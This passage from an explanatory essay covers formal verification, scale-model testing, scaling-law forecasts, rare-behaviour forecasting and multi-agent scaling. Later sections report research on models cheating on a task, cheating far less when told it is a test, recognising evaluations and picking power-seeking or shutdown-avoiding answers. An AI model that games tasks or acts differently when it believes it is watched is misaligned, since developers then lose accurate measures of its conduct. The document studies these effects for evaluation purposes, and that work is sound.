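Fonseca and colleagues also counted a year of reported bugs in four widely used systems without proofs, including Cassandra. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warned against comparing the totals with those of the verified systems, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. The difference in protocol bugs is still good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. A verified part can fail only if its programmers make a mistake and the proof has a flaw that hides it.

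A study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, supports the same conclusion. According to Fonseca and colleagues, it tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof.

The connecting code where most bugs were found typically has only a few hundred lines, so tests can concentrate on it and skip the verified parts. The researchers built testing tools on this principle, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Because they designed the tools after finding the bugs, this result does not show how many new bugs the tools would catch.

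### Proofs written by AI systems

Until recently, most engineers did not use proofs because writing them took too much work. In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, from the AI company Anthropic, reported that its language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, which specialises in software verification.

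The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a small program on huge numbers of random inputs and look for crashes. Claude had to prove that the same program would not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own checks on any input below 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so random tests can sample only a negligible share of them. Claude produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and a proof checker called Rocq verified them. During the project, which took a few weeks, Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

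EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions, and several of them exclude exactly the interactions that make inference from parts difficult:

- The proofs cover 239 test programs, about two for each library. Another program may call the same library in an order that none of them uses.
- Each test program does one thing at a time. Most large applications run several threads at once, and two threads can damage each other's data although each would be harmless alone.
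- All the code is fixed in advance, so a proof does not carry over to a program that loads a different version of a library later.
- Memory is limited to a fixed amount, and the proofs use a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They say nothing about hardware that departs from the model.

A library could give wrong answers without crashing. In one case, the project also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard.

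Engineers cannot yet conclude from these results that two of the libraries are safe when combined. For that, each proof would have to state what the library assumes about its callers, and another proof would have to show that the callers meet those assumptions. But with these results, building such a chain of proofs takes much less work than it did.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the main software library of the Signal messaging system. They proved secrecy and authentication properties of the protocol and connected them to the unmodified machine code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people do have to trust, which specify what the library should do and describe how the processor behaves. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary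 Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a similar proof about a complete program on x86, a much more common type of processor than RISC-V.

Users may not know which code a proof covers and which it assumes is correct. The cryptographic library libcrux has proofs, but it relied on a layer of code, assumed to be correct, that wraps special processor instructions, and a bug in that layer made the library give wrong results. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the library's developers, argued that it makes no difference to affected users which layer contained the error. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for the developers that documentation must be precise about what a proof covers and assumes, and said they had begun revising theirs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would drop the phrase "formally verified software"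 and have people name the properties proved.

Parnas objected to relying on proofs because they covered only very short programs and because there was no trustworthy specification. AI systems have largely overcome the first problem but not the second. A specification for a missile defence would have to include assumptions about the enemy's decoys and tactics, and a proof checker cannot establish whether those assumptions are true.

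## Extrapolating from small to large by a measured law

Proofs that cover every size are rare, but if engineers know the law by which a quantity changes with size, they can measure it on something small and calculate it for something large. This is *extrapolation*, using results from tested conditions to predict behaviour outside them. It works only if the law still holds at the larger size.

### Towing a model ship

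Naval architects have extrapolated this way since the nineteenth century. They tow a small model of a hull through a tank of water and measure the drag before a shipyard builds the full-size hull. Most of the drag comes from the waves the hull pushes up and from water rubbing along its surface.

The waves depend on the Froude number, *v*/√(*gL*), where *v* is the speed, *L* the length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A model and a ship with the same Froude number make waves of the same shape. A 1:25 model must therefore travel at 1/√25, or one fifth, of the ship's speed. For a 200-metre ship travelling at 10 metres a second, engineers tow an 8-metre model at 2 metres a second.

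Friction depends on a different quantity, the Reynolds number, *vL*/*ν*, where *ν* measures how thick the fluid is. The model has one fifth of the speed and 1/25 of the length, so in the same fluid its Reynolds number is 125 times too small. To match it, engineers would have to tow the model at 250 metres a second, which would make the waves completely wrong. No single speed reproduces both effects, so they treat friction separately:

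1. They measure the total drag on the model.
2. They calculate the friction on the model from a standard formula and subtract it.
3. They multiply the remainder, which is mostly wave drag, by 25³, or 15,625.
4. They calculate the friction on the full-size hull from the same formula and add it.

Suppose the model's drag is 90 newtons, of which 62 are friction according to the formula. The other 28, multiplied by 15,625, become about 438,000 newtons at full size. If the ship has 7,000 square metres of hull under water, its friction is about 492,000 newtons, for a total of 930,000. Multiplying all 90 newtons by 15,625 would give 1.4 million newtons, which is 50 percent too high.

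Engineers trust this method because they understand the physics of both effects and have compared many predictions with the drag of finished ships. It can still miss an effect that neither number covers. For example, a fast propeller can lower the water pressure so much that bubbles of vapour form, which reduce its thrust and erode the metal. These bubbles rarely form in an ordinary tank, because the air pressure is the same as at sea while everything else is scaled down. Laboratories therefore test propellers under reduced air pressure, but engineers who didn't know about the problem would discover it only at sea.

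### Why software can jump

Ships suit this method because water and steel mostly respond smoothly. Parnas used this kind of smoothness to explain why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Continuous functions describe those other products, which therefore "can contain no hidden surprises", because a small change in input always causes a correspondingly small change in output. Engineers have to check that each part stays within its normal operating range, and they can use mathematics to infer how the system behaves between the values they test.

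A digital system instead moves between separate states, and it may behave very differently from one state to the next. Engineers could test the earliest digital systems exhaustively because they had few states. A modern computer has far too many states for that, but it is built from many copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely. Neither method works for software, because it has an enormous number of states and little repetition.

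The failure that destroyed Ariane 5, for example, began with a number conversion in its navigation unit. The conversion worked for every value up to 32,767 and failed above that, so tests at 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 would all have succeeded without showing a worsening trend.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. A steel column under a growing load hardly bends until it suddenly buckles, which is why Parnas limited his claim to the normal operating range. Some properties of software do change smoothly. For example, the average delay in a queue rises with load along a known curve. Averages over many cases can follow a law even when individual cases change abruptly, so engineers can sometimes predict a program's overall performance even when they can't predict what it will do next.

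### Forecasting GPT-4

AI language models show both kinds of behaviour. During training, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, and for each token equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25 percent would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. Developers report the average loss over many tokens, which falls smoothly as they use more computation for training.

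OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used this smoothness to forecast a model before it existed. OpenAI trained small models by the same methods and fitted the curve

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

to their losses. *C* is the amount of computation, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation OpenAI used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss came out very close to it.

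Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short program. Here the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. A model's *pass rate* on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, fell approximately as a power of the computation. Suppose, for example, that this quantity halves each time computation grows tenfold. For a single problem, the pass rate would then rise as follows:

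| Computation | Negative logarithm of the pass rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 10 percent |
| 10 | 1.15 | 32 percent |
| 100 | 0.58 | 56 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 75 percent |

OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Because OpenAI could not adjust the curve afterwards, their accuracy is much stronger evidence than a good fit to known results.

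OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast. The method needs problems that every small model solves at least occasionally in a large number of attempts, so it can predict how an existing ability will improve, but not how strong an ability will be if the small models lack it.

A trend can also reverse. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Among earlier models, larger ones scored worse. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

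### How often task scores follow a trend

Researchers have since tried to forecast scores on many other tasks, usually in two stages. They predict a large model's loss from the losses of smaller models, and then predict its score from its loss. The first stage is well established, but the second is much less dependable.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable improvement. Only 18 of them (39 percent) closely followed a simple curve relating score to loss. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low before rising steeply.

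The trend also depended on choices that seem unimportant. Changing the sample of text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets appeared better. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed clearly different trends between the groups. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's results and improved steadily in the other's, partly because the two groups gave the models different numbers of answer choices.

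The 39 percent figure describes one collection of tasks and models, so it is not a general success rate. Some of the irregular results may come from weak data. In one case, the trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses were too close together. But the original researchers used well-known tasks and training data, so the irregular cases are hard to dismiss as oddities.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model gives to the wrong answers. If a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 10 to 20 percent, but the probability of the most popular wrong answer rises from 5 to 25 percent, the larger model gets wrong a question that the smaller one got right. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities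 of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right one.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more hopeful results. It skips the intermediate stage and fits scores directly to the amount of computation, and finds that scores on several popular tests then follow a predictable curve. This suggests that better methods could increase the number of predictable tasks, which is consistent with Lourie and colleagues, who also found some.

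By 2026, some researchers had turned to the easier problem of predicting which of several models will do better, but not their exact scores. Most forecasting methods need a family of models trained at different sizes, which a developer with a single new model does not have. Two models with nearly the same loss can also differ substantially in what they can do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) instead ranks models by measuring how each one processes records of experts doing the task. A ranking is enough to choose between two models, but it doesn't establish whether the better one is good enough.

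### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The longest argument has been about tasks on which scores stay low and then rise steeply as models get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and large ones have it. On such a task, models below a certain size do no better than guessing, and larger ones score well above that level. Examples included multi-step reasoning and some programming tasks. A developer who tested only small models would have had no warning that larger ones could do these tasks.

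Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method may create the jump. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, sudden jumps appear when only a completely correct answer earns credit. The probability the model assigns to each correct token rises smoothly over the same range of model sizes.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and mistakes in different steps are statistically independent. If the model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^10:

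| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent |

If a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step task improves from 50 to 80 percent, a test of 20 whole tasks might show only two successes where there had been none. When the rate per step then improves from 90 to 99 percent, success at the whole task rises from 35 to 90 percent. Researchers who had measured single steps would have expected this improvement. The logarithm of the whole-task success rate also tracks progress on single steps, because the logarithm of *p*^10 is ten times the logarithm of *p*. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 used the logarithm of the pass rate.

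The jump is still real for someone who needs the whole task done, because a program with nine correct lines and one wrong one may be useless. Schaeffer and colleagues show that developers can sometimes predict such a jump, but the prediction requires a task that researchers can divide into steps and a correct account of how the steps combine.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes later experiments in which sharp improvements remained even with smooth measures. In one account, a model performs at chance until its loss falls below a threshold, then improves steadily. The threshold differs from task to task, so a forecaster who knows a future model's exact loss still does not know which new tasks it will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues cite further work on abilities that stay "stubbornly emergent".

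Researchers have also seen abrupt changes while a single model is training. The review describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another explanation, that larger models become predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt and at following instructions. Many tasks could then seem to become possible at once because they all need these skills. If this is right, researchers could forecast the skills instead of each task, but they would have to know beforehand which tasks depend on them.

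The dispute is partly about what "emergent" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that an ability counts as emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extending a trend from smaller models. By that definition, an ability can stop being emergent when someone finds a better measure.

### From ten thousand tests to a hundred million uses

A developer may also need to extrapolate when the model stays the same and only its use grows. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous once in a million conversations. The developer has only a 1 percent chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests, but it should happen about 100 times in 100 million real conversations.

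A run of 10,000 tests with no failures gives little reassurance about 100 million conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, it supports only a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 30,000 failures. To support a lower rate without running millions of tests, the developer has to learn more from each test than whether it failed.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to do this. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Each question therefore has an *elicitation probability*, which is how often the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour if it answered that question many times. A question that the model refuses to answer 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in a single test, but its elicitation probability is 0.1 percent. The method has four steps:

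1. Collect a sample of questions, perhaps 1,000, of the kind that users will ask.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each one, either by asking it many times or by calculating the probability of a particular answer from the model.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve that shows how the highest probability rises as the number of questions grows.
4. Extend the curve to the number of questions expected in real use.

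The curve comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel pattern, which implies that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability falls as a power of the number of questions. OpenAI's curve for coding scores has the same form.

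Here is an invented example in which that quantity halves each time the number of questions grows tenfold:

| Number of questions | Typical highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 percent |
| 1,000 | 1.8 percent |
| 10,000 | 14 percent |
| 100,000 | 37 percent |

A developer who asked 1,000 questions once each would probably see nothing wrong. But the highest elicitation probability would rise quickly, and the developer could use that to predict that some questions in a set of 100,000 would often produce the behaviour.

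The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and checked the forecasts against larger samples. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent were.

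A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. But developers mainly want to avoid underestimating a danger. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the data. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers let the model write full answers and checked whether they contained key information. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

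They also asked whether instructions from a business customer might make a model choose harmful actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They used multiple-choice questions and predicted the highest probability of a harmful choice with an average error of five percentage points. A model that picks a harmful answer to a question might not carry out the action, so this result is less informative about real use.

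The method rests on several assumptions:

- **The test questions resemble real ones.** Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source. In practice, people who want harmful information change their requests when the first ones fail.
- **The sample already shows the pattern of the extremes.** The fit uses only ten values, so an unlucky sample can spoil it, and a rare kind of question that is missing from the sample will not affect the curve at all.
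- **The curve continues.** The researchers checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. A popular chatbot answers billions, so a sample of 1,000 would have to support a forecast a million times its size.

Within these limits, the method gives a developer much more information than a record without failures does. It resembles the Navy's analysis of Trident flights more than a count of hits, because it measures how near each test came to failure.

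### When a model recognises the test

A ship's hull responds to water the same way in a tank as at sea, but a language model may respond differently to a test than to a real user, because the wording of a test can reveal that it is one. If the model does respond differently, the test measures the wrong rate, and fitting a curve to the results will not correct the error.

Models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones.

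The experiment does not show whether models notice tests without being asked, or whether noticing changes their behaviour. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one study found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers changed models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. The models' behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model.

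One measurement from November 2026 found a large effect in a new model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task belonged to a test of how agents behave:

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
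|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 percent | 53 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34 percent | 7 percent |

A developer who measured Fable 5.2 only in tests that it recognised might expect cheating in 7 percent of cases and get several times as much. The author called the result tentative because it comes from a single artificial task and a few days' work. The difference between the two models still matters, because a developer who had checked the older one would have concluded that recognition had little effect.

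Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI handled long tasks in tests and in comparable real work. The tasks required an agent to respond properly to a warning or restriction. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results, while giving it a false purpose worsened them. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that models often guess a test's purpose wrongly.

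Recognising a test can make a model look better or worse, and the effect can change from one version of a model to the next. These findings therefore do not give developers a single correction for every test, like the one for friction on a ship. Anthropic's reviewers found signs that recognising a test had influenced a real choice in 43 percent of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little indication of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

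One way developers can try to make tests harder to recognise is to take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the original model. Judging models still rated conversations that had originally involved one company's models as more natural than others, even after new models had rewritten the last nine messages. Developers can also monitor models in real use, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists alongside fixed tests and simulated use. This gives the true rate, but only after people have begun to rely on the system.

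### A law for groups of agents

The curves for single models do not show how several models will perform together, since agents can withhold information or misunderstand each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues looked for a law that predicts how such groups perform. A revised version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, up from 180, and puts the resulting formula through harder tests.

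The formula predicts a success rate from factors such as the model's general ability, the number of tools a task requires, the number of agents and how much they communicate. The researchers repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the rest. It accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in success. When they measured a model's ability by how well it did alone on these tasks, instead of by a general index, the figure rose to 41 percent.

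A formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36 percent of the variation in success rates. The full formula, which had 20 adjustable numbers and included several measures of how the agents interacted, accounted for about one percentage point more. The interaction measures therefore added very little to the prediction.

The formula was much better at choosing how to organise the agents. It chose correctly for 87 percent of the combinations left out of the fitting, compared with 20 percent for choosing at random among the five arrangements and 54 percent for a rule based only on the model's ability. But those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks as the ones used for fitting. When the researchers left out a whole set, the formula predicted success rates on it poorly, so a developer with a new kind of task would still have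 to test groups of agents on that task.

Adding agents tended to reduce success if a single agent already completed more than about 45 percent of the tasks. On two sets of tasks added in the revision, this rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. However, each success rate there came from only 20 tasks, so it could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

The revision also changes the meaning of an earlier result, the 17-fold error amplification in groups whose members never checked each other. This figure estimates how much extra work errors caused, based on records of what the agents wrote. The groups failed tasks at only 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

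Larger groups are harder to predict. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) a group needs grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. The curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. But three agents averaged 11 turns when they worked separately and 26 when they discussed their work, so the number of turns also depends on how the agents work together.

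In one experiment with up to nine agents, the success of groups built from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose with group size up to seven agents and then fell. A developer who had tested groups of one, three and five would have seen only improvement.
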